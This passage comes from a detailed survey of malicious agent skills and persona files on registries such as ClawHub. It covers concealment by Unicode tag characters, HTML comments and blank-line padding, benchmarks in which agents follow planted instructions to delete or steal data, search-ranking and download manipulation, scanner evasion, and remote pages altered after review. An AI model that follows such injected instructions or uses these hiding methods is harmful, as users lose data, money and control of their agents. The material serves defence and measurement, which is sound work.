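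Pillar called this the Rules File Backdoor and showed that it also worked in GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. A poisoned rules file affects everyone who works on the project and often survives when somebody copies the project to start a new one. Pillar demonstrated the attack but reported no victims. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for checking. However, on 1 May 2025 GitHub began showing a warning on its site when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

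Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, gives every character a number. It includes a block of "tag" characters that duplicate the ordinary keyboard characters, with each number raised by a fixed amount. In hexadecimal, capital A is 41 and its tag version is E0041. Most editors and browsers display nothing for tag characters, so a paragraph written in them looks like an empty line. But a language model receives tokens derived from the numbers, and several models can read text written this way and follow it.

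Other invisible characters have no width. A publisher can use two of them as the zeros and ones of a coded message, or scatter them through a visible sentence so that a scanner doesn't detect a suspicious phrase. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* lists invisible Unicode among the techniques attackers use against software generally.

Two other methods hide instructions without special characters. Markdown files may contain HTML comments, which authors normally use for notes to themselves. GitHub and the registries' web pages don't display these comments, but an agent that opens SKILL.md reads the raw file, including the comments. A publisher can also put an instruction several hundred blank lines below the apparent end of the document, as with the malaria line, which came after 733 blank lines.

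VirusTotal reported on 21 October 2026 that it had analysed 35,878 submitted skills and classed 6,637 as malicious. The publisher had hidden the harmful instruction in 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%).

| Method | Malicious skills that used it |
|---|---|
| Blank lines before the instruction | 56 |
| HTML comment | 28 |
| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 |

These figures are minimums, because VirusTotal counted a skill only when the instruction its system had flagged was in the hidden part. However, some of the six Unicode cases were proofs of concept with harmless or placeholder commands.

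Hidden text accounted for only 1.4% of malicious skills, though it gets a lot of attention. In the rest, anyone who opened the files could have seen the harmful instruction or code. Of all the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language, so a reader can see the whole text and still miss the problem. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a copy of a legitimate presentation-making skill with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines call a "backup" script that uploads the user's files to an outside server.

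A careful reviewer might not object to an instruction to make backups in a presentation skill, since some presentation tools do make them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a reviewer has to know what a skill is supposed to do to tell an injected instruction from an intended one, and the short description at the top of the skill is too vague to establish that. Reviewers also need to check the description itself, because it is in the system prompt from the start.

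### How to reveal hidden text

Each hiding method has a simple countermeasure. To find comments and padding, a reviewer should open the raw file instead of the formatted page and go to the very end, past any blank space. Reading tag characters requires a small program that subtracts the fixed distance and prints the ordinary letters. VirusTotal recommends removing zero-width characters, decoding or rejecting tags, and collapsing long runs of blank lines before scanning the text. A scanner that searches for phrases before this cleaning will miss any phrase with invisible characters between its words.

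Rejecting every file that contains invisible characters would block legitimate files, because emoji use them too. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, offers a free scanner that raises a serious alert for more than ten tag characters in a row, since a long run is likely to be a message. In February 2026 the blogger ran it on ClawHub and on OpenAI's own skills collection. The only invisible characters it found were in emoji and in test files for other scanners, which fits VirusTotal's later count of six.

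The same author added invisible instructions to a copy of OpenAI's security-best-practices skill. With automatic approval of commands switched on, Claude Code followed them and ran a command. On 10 February, about a week later, it consistently detected the hidden text and refused. Anthropic's web app had no such protection for skills when the author checked. Whether hidden instructions work therefore depends on the model, the product and when they are tried, so a reviewer cannot rely on the agent to refuse.

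One skill in VirusTotal's collection, called agent-hardening, is presented as a tool for checking an agent's memory files for invisible characters. Its title and headings contain 888 of these characters, which spell out an instruction to add a slogan to the agent's permanent memory. The slogan is harmless, but once the agent has stored it, uninstalling the skill may not remove it. VirusTotal advises that no skill should be able to change SOUL.md, AGENTS.md or similar files without the user's explicit approval.

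A harmful file can also reach an agent without going through a registry. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Someone who reviews every skill they install would have no reason to look for instructions in that folder.

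### From 98,380 skills to 157

Suspicious text alone does not show that a skill is malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* is the most careful attempt so far to identify malicious skills. The researchers searched the 98,380 skills listed on skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026 for 14 patterns, such as code that collects stored passwords and text that overrides earlier instructions. They used fixed search rules for the scripts and GPT-5.2 to help judge the prose. This produced 4,287 candidates.

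They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a sealed container containing fake keys as bait, invoking it several times with different inputs and recording its files, commands and network connections. Of the 4,287 candidates, 762 triggered at least one runtime indicator, for example by sending the bait to an outside server or by unpacking concealed code. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed the 157 skills that both rated at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers.

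The confirmed rate is 0.16%, or about one skill in 630. The true rate is at least that high, but it is unclear how much higher. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. The same proportion across all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would add roughly 80 skills and bring the rate to 0.24%. However, 93.2% of the rechecked sample contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated within the minute. A dormant trigger is not proof of malice. If every skill with one were malicious, the rate would be above 4%. That seems very unlikely, but the study's data do not rule out a rate well above 0.24%.

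The study sorts attackers into two types, Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers. The 110 Data Thief skills download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys. The 16 Agent Hijacker skills override the agent's instructions without downloading anything. Eight skills do both, and the remaining 23 do neither. The study treats the two types as distinct strategies because skills that fetch outside code had about nine times lower odds of containing an override.

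That statistic is weaker than it looks because a single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54%) by copying one template. Each copy impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries, and all contained the same 26 lines, including "Your credentials, your choice". At least 83 of the 85 fetch outside code, and counting them separately treats one publisher's habit as 83 independent observations. Without those 83, and assuming none of them also contained an override, the odds ratio is about 0.4 instead of 0.1. With only 74 skills left, an odds ratio of 0.4 could be due to chance.

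Distinguishing the two types still helps anyone building defences. Monitoring a program's network activity can catch a thief, but it will miss a hijacker whose whole attack is a paragraph of instructions. Written instructions matter even in theft. Of the 632 separate problems the researchers labelled, 84% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in executable code.

The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Before that, users had gone up to three months without a reliable way to tell these skills from the rest.

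### ClawHavoc

The two registries in that study did not include ClawHub, which had the best-known outbreak. In early 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc planted skills there that installed malware. At the time, according to the security company Snyk, a publisher's GitHub account needed to be only one week old.

ToxicSkills, a study by Snyk's researchers (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*), describes the usual methods. In the most common one, the skill's setup instructions direct the agent to install a program from another site, so the skill itself can look clean. Some attackers put the program in a password-protected archive, which stops malware scanners from looking inside, and give the agent the password.

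The published counts grew quickly, and they don't all cover the same skills:

| Date | Malicious skills counted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | More than 30 | OpenSourceMalware, cited by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 5 February 2026 | 76, of which 8 were still available | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| Cited in September 2026 | More than 800, roughly 20% of ClawHub | Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* |
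| 10 November 2026 | More than 575 | Acronis, cited by Pogorelec |

The 30 malicious skills OpenSourceMalware reported were the first documented coordinated campaign against OpenClaw and Claude Code users. Snyk's count of 76 includes only the skills its staff had time to confirm by hand, and one party had generated more than 40 skills from a single pattern. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, gives the figure of 800, and Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) gives the latest figure. Because these two counts come from different sources, the drop from 800 to 575 doesn't show that the problem shrank. Only some of these skills may belong to ClawHavoc itself.

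The 20% figure is consistent with ClawHub's size in the first days of February, when it had about 4,000 skills. By March it had 33,399 listings, and the same 800 skills would have been 2.4% of them. A burst of uploads from a few accounts can make up a large share of a small registry, so a percentage from February is a poor guide to the risk of installing something today.

### Why the estimates differ so much

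Most of the disagreement disappears once each figure is next to its definition.

| Share | What the researchers counted | Skills examined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (157) | Malicious behaviour seen in a test run and confirmed by two people | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | *Do Not Mention This to the User* |
| 1.9% (76) | Malicious content confirmed by hand, with some flagged skills still unreviewed | 3,984 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
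| 5.2% | A pattern that strongly suggests malicious intent | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
| 13.4% (534) | At least one critical issue, according to a scanner | 3,984 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 18.5% (6,637) | Classed as malicious by VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted to VirusTotal, by October 2026 | VirusTotal |
| 26.1% (8,126) | At least one vulnerability of any severity | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Liu and colleagues |

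The 26.1% figure is the most likely to mislead, because Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless programming and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. They say their method cannot reliably distinguish the three. A skill counts as vulnerable if it installs other software without fixing the version number, which is bad practice but not an attack. Their classifier's results also varied somewhat when they repeated or reworded its instructions, so they put the true share at 23% to 30%. Excluding security-testing tools lowers the 26.1% to 24.8%.

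The 5.2% and the 0.16% are the most informative pair, because they come from the same two registries a month apart and the two teams share several members. The 5.2% is the share of skills containing text or code of a kind that usually means trouble, while the 0.16% is the share seen misbehaving. Part of this roughly thirtyfold gap comes from attacks that didn't activate in the test, but a good deal must come from legitimate skills that need to read keys or contact servers to work.

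ClawHub's figures are higher partly because it had an outbreak of malicious skills, and partly because Snyk examined every skill the registry had ever hosted, including those it had since removed. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. Malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear, so this exclusion probably made the remaining skills look safer. VirusTotal's 18.5% describes files that people or services had submitted for checking, so it does not measure any registry, and several of its malicious skills are near-copies of each other.

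Some figures are even larger. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills show malicious behaviour "or security issues", though security issues account for most of that figure. Many of these numbers come from companies that sell scanning and benefit commercially from alarming headline figures. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Snyk explains its categories clearly.

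Installers who keep to widely used skills probably face less risk than the registry-wide percentages suggest. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But popularity is a weak safeguard, because publishers can inflate download counts, and Snyk saw malicious skills with significant counts before they were removed.

None of the figures includes the garden shop's rule about peat-free compost. The nearest category is what Liu and colleagues call behaviour manipulation: subtle instructions that alter the agent's decisions, for example by biasing its choice of tools. They found it in 26 of 1,218 skills, but they deliberately oversampled rare problems, so this count doesn't show how common it is among skills overall. Most of these studies would count a skill that favours its publisher's products as clean.

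### How often agents obey

A malicious file does harm only if the agent loads it and does what it says. The risk from installing one skill is roughly

P(harm) = P(malicious) × P(loaded | malicious) × P(obeyed | loaded)

The prevalence studies give a rough value for the first term. Benchmarks estimate the last term by planting instructions in skills and recording what agents do. The middle term depends on what the user asks for, and nobody seems to have measured it on real machines.

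In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 23 skills for work such as editing documents, handling payments and healthcare. They paired these instructions with tasks to make 202 tests, which they ran on agents including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 76 tests, the planted instruction called for something an agent should never do, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, the requested action, such as sending a copy of each edited document to a backup server, could be fine or harmful depending on the circumstances.

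For the ambiguous lines, the researchers added a rule to the agent's system prompt that either authorised the action, in which case the agent should carry it out, or forbade it, in which case carrying it out was a clear failure. This is a fairer test than counting how often the agent obeys, since an agent that refused every backup would be secure but not very useful. It also avoids the question of what the agent should do without a rule, which the researchers consider debatable.

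Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against the most susceptible of the leading models, and some agents followed instructions to destroy data or lock the user's files as ransomware does. Attackers succeed more often when they can try several versions. When the researchers varied the skill, the position of the line and the user's task over five runs, more than half of the plainly harmful instructions succeeded at least once on most models.

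An installed skill arrives as instructions, so defences that look for commands hidden in data don't help. The agent has to decide which instructions its user would reject, and that often depends on facts outside the file, such as whether the company has approved the backup server. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models and simple filters won't solve the problem. Their results support the claim about filters better than the claim about models, since a more capable model might well judge context better.

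Results for newer models are not yet reassuring. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) tested planted instructions meant to cause five kinds of harm, including disclosing, altering and deleting data. The ranges below run from the least successful kind to the most successful.

| Agent or model | Planted harm occurred | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 | 67% to 76% | 61% to 72% |
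| Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 61% to 80% | 50% to 61% |
| DeepSeek Pro | 87% to 89% | 63% to 72% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Skill-Inject's. The attacks were designed to serve the attacker and the user at once, which makes them stronger than most of those researchers have found on registries. The scores also appear to count an attack as successful if it works in either of two attempts, and Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are not their developers' most capable models. Even so, the right-hand column shows that the agent finished its assigned task in at least half the runs, so a user checking the result would often have found nothing wrong with it.

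## How registries rank and review specifications

Users have little reason to investigate an agent that finishes its task while doing harm, so what a registry does with a file before anyone installs it matters a lot. The registry decides how high the file ranks in search results and whether to block it, attach a warning or let it through. Most of the research concerns ClawHub, which publishes its code and review results.

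### Getting found

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, a study from the University of Maryland, follows a submitted skill through search, selection by an agent, and review. The researchers changed only the SKILL.md text of 100 real ClawHub skills. They tested the malicious versions on their own copy of the review system, so none reached the public.

Their model of ClawHub's ranking gives a skill *s* the following score for a search *q*:

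*S*(*s*, *q*) = lexical match + vector match + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

Lexical match raises a skill's score for words it shares with the search, vector match for closeness in meaning as measured by embeddings, and the last term for popularity. A random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills averaged 579 downloads, which adds about 0.51 to the score if the logarithm is natural. The most downloaded skill in the study's own collection had 41,665, about 72 times as many, which adds about 0.85, only 0.34 more. The logarithm stops a few very popular skills from taking every top position, but it also means that a new skill gains a lot from its first few hundred downloads, real or fake.

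Publishers can also influence the vector match. The researchers added a short string of words chosen to match a popular search, and the modified skills outscored the baseline in 74% of cases when given an average download count. Modified skills with no downloads beat ClawHub's newest listings 94% of the time at launch and 40% of the time an hour later, presumably because the other new skills had begun to collect downloads. One printed example ends in a jumble of words about quizzes, games and flags, which a human reader would find odd but which doesn't lower the score.

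### Getting chosen

After a search, the agent often picks from the list of results. In the second experiment, agents chose between an original skill and a copy that did the same thing but had one extra promotional sentence in its description. The sentence might call the skill the most advanced for its purpose, tell the agent to choose it, or describe it as actively maintained or trusted. With 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill, each of the four models made 2,000 choices. On average, the agents chose the copy with the promotional sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference, and boasts and direct instructions were the most effective.

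The sentence may not fully explain the preference for the copy. In the study's printed examples, the copy also has "-pro" added to its name, and a model could well prefer "travel-manager-pro" to "travel-manager" for that reason alone. This makes little practical difference, because publishers choose names as freely as descriptions.

A self-description is weak evidence because a careless publisher can claim that security engineers have checked its skill as easily as a careful one can. A human shopper knows to discount such language, but these agents largely treated it as true.

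### Why downloads are weak evidence

Publishers can inflate download counts, though these seem more trustworthy because they are meant to come from other people. In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, later OpenClaw's lead security adviser, told The Stack that he had inflated the count of his own test skill to over 4,000, which was possible because the registry did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. Under the Maryland formula, that count would add about 0.66.

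The download counter was still vulnerable in March. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a function that let anyone raise a skill's count without logging in. The company, which sells security software, published a test skill that reported each user's name and network domain, then requested more than 20,000 fake downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category, and users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days. When Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, the agent picked this one and cited its high score. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort reporting it.

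Even download counts that nobody has inflated mostly measure attention. According to Xiong and Zhang, the top 10% of skills receive 47% of all downloads, and 78% of listings have neither a star nor a comment, so the download count is often the only sign that anyone has tried a skill. They also tested whether download counts predicted which skills would still be listed about three weeks later, but the relationship changed direction when they restricted the data to skills created by 20 March. Ranking by downloads also reinforces itself, since skills near the top get more downloads.

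Audits disagree about whether popular skills are safer. Snyk's clean result for the most used skills on skills.sh suggests that they are, but *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of highly popular ClawHub skills failed its audit. That audit blocks a skill if any one of several initial checks returns "block", so the figure probably reflects the strictness of the test as much as the quality of the skills.

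### ClawHub's layers of review

ClawHub began automated malware scanning after its first wave of malicious skills. Under the policy that OpenClaw announced with VirusTotal, a benign result brought automatic approval, a suspicious one added a warning, and only a malicious one blocked downloads. By June 2026, OpenClaw was using three scanners and a language model that weighed their results:

| Layer | What it examines | Skills flagged, of 67,453 |
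|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Dangerous patterns in code and text, such as access to stored passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| VirusTotal | Signs of known malware, using about 70 antivirus engines | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA | Hidden instructions, excessive powers, and mismatches between stated purpose and behaviour | 32,856 (48.7%) |
| ClawScan, the language-model reviewer | The three results above, plus the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history | 206 malicious, 25,504 suspicious |

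By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer listed VirusTotal as part of a skill's audit page. It listed SkillSpector, the A.I.G scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's own analysis. A skill can now receive Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, along with a separate risk level for how much power it has. A tool that publishes blog posts may get Review and medium risk only because it can act through the user's account. *Security Audits* also states that a Pass is not a guarantee.

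*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* tested a local copy of the earlier system, which combined fixed rules, a language-model reviewer and VirusTotal. The researchers took 47 skills that all three had judged clean and made 94 malicious versions, each with one openly harmful instruction. The system judged none of the 94 clean but classed only 68% as malicious, so a registry that blocks only skills classed as malicious would have left the other 32% available with a warning. Malicious instructions often escaped blocking after the researchers reworded or rearranged them. The language-model reviewer had flagged every version before these changes, so ClawHub's lenient treatment of suspicious files is part of the problem.

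### SoulScan and persona files

ClawSouls checks persona files with a scanner it built for them. According to ClawSouls' *SoulScan*, the scanner validates the metadata, checks file types and sizes, searches for 53 patterns, assesses the quality of the text, and looks for contradictions in name or tone between the files. Each package starts with 100 points and loses 25 for every error and 5 for every warning. A package with one error scores 75, which ClawSouls labels "low risk", and one with four errors scores zero and is blocked.

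The patterns ClawSouls listed when it launched its registry are about security: prompt injection in several languages, dangerous commands, leaked keys, and attempts to gain more permissions. Some of these patterns suit personas poorly. The list includes "You are now" as a sign of prompt injection, but the purpose of a persona file is to give the model a new identity.

SoulScan also checks for harmful content such as hate speech and fraud. It may recommend that a publisher declare safety laws, but it checks only whether laws exist and doesn't assess what they require. The lines "Don't stand down" and "Have strong opinions" in MJ Rathbun's file do not fit any of the published categories. ClawSouls acknowledges that sophisticated obfuscation may get past SoulScan, and says it is still building a feature to monitor an agent's behaviour at runtime.

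### How far the scanners disagree

OpenClaw expected its three scanners to flag mostly the same skills and reported that they "barely overlap at all". Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, measured the overlap by dividing the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, this is 3,286 / 34,795, or 9.4%. No pair of scanners exceeded 10.4%. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one.

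These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags almost half the registry. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 16%. It flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that the fixed rules flagged, compared with 49% of skills overall. SkillSpector accounts for about 26,500 of the roughly 29,000 skills that only one scanner flagged. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from SkillSpector, which NVIDIA designed to warn about powerful skills in general.

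The scanners' results differed more sharply for the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, and SkillSpector only 14. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers counted missing and failed scans as not flagged. ClawScan also received VirusTotal's results before classifying the skills, so its verdicts are not an independent standard. Koc and colleagues call these verdicts "silver" labels to distinguish them from human judgements.

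Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's language-model, fixed-rule and VirusTotal scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two people with experience in software security then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and settled their differences through discussion. By those labels, the worst scanner caught 22% of the skills that deserved a flag and the best caught 61%. A skill deserved a flag if it raised any definite concern that needed human review, a much broader category than malware. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

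### What a repository adds

A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but ordinary inside a password manager's source code. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined skills that scanners had flagged, taking this kind of context into account. The dataset contained 238,180 skills, and failure rates ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and registry. Of the 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five tools had all scanned, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool and 33 by all five.

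The researchers then sampled 2,887 pairs of a skill and its source GitHub repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as high risk. A language model compared each skill with the repository's documentation and code. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The comparison cost about one US cent per pair, so a registry could easily afford it.

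This strongly suggests that most of the original alarms were false, but 0.52% is not a measured rate of malice. The model received at most 200 lines of the skill and project description and 100 lines from each of three other files, and an attacker could build a plausible project around a malicious skill. Two people checked a sample of the repositories and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The study also left ClawHub out of this step because skills uploaded there do not come with a repository.

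This kind of context would do little to help detect a biased persona, because the repository will match the file if the publisher holds the same views throughout the project.

### Tests with known answers

Scanner disagreements are hard to settle when nobody knows which skills are malicious. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They took 703 of the malicious skills from real registries and 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and generated the other 3,214 with a language model. They kept a generated skill only if it passed a test in a sealed environment. A text-only attack also passed if the agent recognised it and refused.

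| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

Scanners that analyze meaning catch more, but they also flag many useful skills that install software or request access. VirusTotal's count of four false alarms is misleadingly low because the benign skills were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

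Results also depend heavily on which attacks are tested. On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, a rise of 66 percentage points. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of them delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines recognise. A registry that judged scanners only by past attacks would therefore rank VirusTotal among the best and be poorly prepared for attacks made of text.

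One category in the benchmark, instructions that make an agent put slanted or false content in its answers, comes close to biased values. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and Cisco's language-model scanner caught 32.1%. Sentry's scanner caught over 91% in every category, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the benign skills. Only 12 of the 703 real skills attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions. One of them rewrote the agent's stated purpose to serve the publisher's project.

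### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 files and 160 are malicious, which is close to the lowest confirmed rate in the prevalence studies. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 152 malicious files and 4,992 that are not malicious.

- It correctly flags 0.95 × 160 = 152 files and misses 8.
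- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992 files.
- That makes about 5,140 flags, of which 3% are right.

At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 860 hours to check them all. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15% for half the flags to be correct. At the rates from MalSkillBench, Sentry's scanner would flag about 23,500 files in this registry, of which fewer than 1% would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag about 130, roughly a quarter of them correctly, and miss 125 malicious files.

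This problem is easy to miss in published accuracy figures. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their scanner catches 95.2% of malicious skills and that 80.2% of its flags are right. They tested it on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills (117 each). These figures imply that it flags nearly a quarter of benign skills, and in the registry above fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Zhao and colleagues sensibly used the scanner to find candidates, then confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub through test runs and manual checks.

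A second scanner with the same accuracy helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Such a scanner would flag about 144 malicious files and 250 benign ones out of the 5,140 already flagged, so 37% of the remaining flags would be right. But two language models that both flag any skill that asks for a password will make many of the same mistakes. A second scan would be fast enough to be practical, since a language model in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) read the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes.

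ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available because blocking all 25,504 of them would have removed 38% of the registry, and most of those skills are probably legitimate. But when more than a third of all listings carry a warning, users have little reason to take any particular warning seriously.

### What got through

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the registry's main defences. The team found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two offered help with a trading website and installed software that steals data from Macs. ClawHub's audit had given one of these two a Pass, although the skill's fake setup step matched the pattern in over 300 skills from the ClawHavoc campaign.

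A third skill, omnicogg, also delivered Mac malware, and its publisher had built it to get past scanners. *Anatomy of a Deception*, by JFrog, another security company, reports more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks. JFrog publicly identified the malware in March, but ClawHub failed to act and still offered the skill in mid-May.

The other two skills used agents to make money for their publishers. One, letssendit, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let the operator buy a new token before anyone else. The second, money-radar, presented itself as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use its referral links, which earned the publisher a commission. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them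 and banned the accounts.

Five cases are too few to show how often malicious skills get through, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against them. But money-radar is a useful example of how a skill can do harm without stealing passwords or damaging files. Anyone who opened its instructions and could read Chinese could have learned that the links tracked referrals, but the people receiving the advice would have seen only a recommendation.

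### When the only fault is the values

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's audit mainly checks coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, requested powers and contents match what users would reasonably expect. This works well for money-radar, because people who ask for a comparison of banks do not expect the adviser to work on commission. A reviewer could also catch the undisclosed 10% rule in plant-order this way, if they consider a preference about compost important enough to mention. But if the publisher adds "prefers peat-free compost" to the description, the skill becomes coherent, and the owner has to decide whether it suits the garden shop.

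Checking coherence helps even less with personas. Guo and colleagues point out that benign skills also define roles, response policies and objectives, so a scanner has to assess whether these serve the advertised task. A persona file has no separate task to compare them with. If it advertises a combative assistant with strong political opinions and describes one, it is coherent.

Some scanners exclude such text by design. Zhao and colleagues' scanner translates instructions into operations such as reading a file or sending data, and drops descriptive text and formatting guidance as "non-operational". That makes sense for tracing theft, but the scanner would probably ignore the instruction "be sceptical of official sources" because it involves no such operation.

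A scanner can still give installers useful facts about a file's values. It could list the preferences in the file, point out any that the description omits, and identify links that pay the publisher. It could also compare a persona with the default file and show which cautions are missing. That comparison would have been informative in Rathbun's case. A scanner cannot establish from the text that the values are wrong, because two reasonable installers may want opposite things. A registry that blocked files because it judged their values wrong would be imposing its own values on both installers.

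### Comparing behaviour before and after

The text also does not show how strongly a file will affect a particular model. To find effects like the librarian persona's refusals to code, someone has to run the same tasks with and without the file and compare what the agent does.

For plant-order, a tester could set up 200 compost purchases in which the peat-free option costs up to 20% more, and run each one in a fresh session before and after installation. If *p* is the share of peat-free orders and *n* the number of purchases on each side, the change and its approximate standard error are

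*d* = *p*(after) − *p*(before)

SE(*d*) ≈ √{[*p*(before)(1 − *p*(before)) + *p*(after)(1 − *p*(after))] / *n*}

If the share rises from 30% to 80%, the change is 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The owner would learn how much the skill changes what she buys, even if she never opens the file. Subtle changes take more purchases to measure. The tester would need about 765 on each side to measure a rise from 50% to 55% with a margin of 5 points.

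The choice of tasks matters more than how the results are calculated. Some tasks should fall outside the file's stated purpose, because installers are least likely to expect effects there. Swapping details between otherwise identical tasks can reveal favouritism. If the agent recommends the same supplier after the tester swaps two companies' prices and reviews, it is probably responding to the name. For a persona, the tasks could include a rejected proposal or an insult, to see whether the agent then publishes something about the person responsible. A third set of runs with a neutral file of similar length would help separate the effect of the file's content from the effect of adding text. The tests also need to use the installer's own model.

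People install these files to change how their agents behave, so a difference in behavior is not automatically a fault. The result is best presented as a list of changes the installer can accept or reject, such as more peat-free orders, shorter answers, or fewer questions before spending money. A registry could run a standard set of tasks on a few popular models and publish the results beside each file, and a certificate could refer to them.

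Such tests miss any preference that the tasks do not bring out, and a publisher who knows the tasks can write a file that does well on them. They also show only how a file behaved on the day of the test. The publisher of money-radar could have served a neutral list of products during testing and switched to the paid links a week later, without changing the skill.

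## Changes after installation and how to contain them

An approval covers only the text that the reviewer read, and the agent may later follow different text. The installed file may send the agent to an outside page that the publisher can edit, or the publisher may release a new version. Files in the agent's workspace may also be rewritten, sometimes by the agent itself. Scanning the installed file again will not reveal changes to an outside page, because the file itself stays the same.

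### Instructions on somebody else's website

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested how far a skill could spread if its harmful part was on a website rather than in the skill's file. It wrote brand-landingpage, a skill that interviews the user about a brand and then builds a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones connected to skills.sh.

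The skill sent agents to a documentation page for their setup instructions. The address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR, and at first it led to the genuine documentation. Once the skill had spread, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the test through GitHub's public records and found no malicious line in the skill file. The file told the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know the address of Google's real site to notice. The file was still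 online in September.

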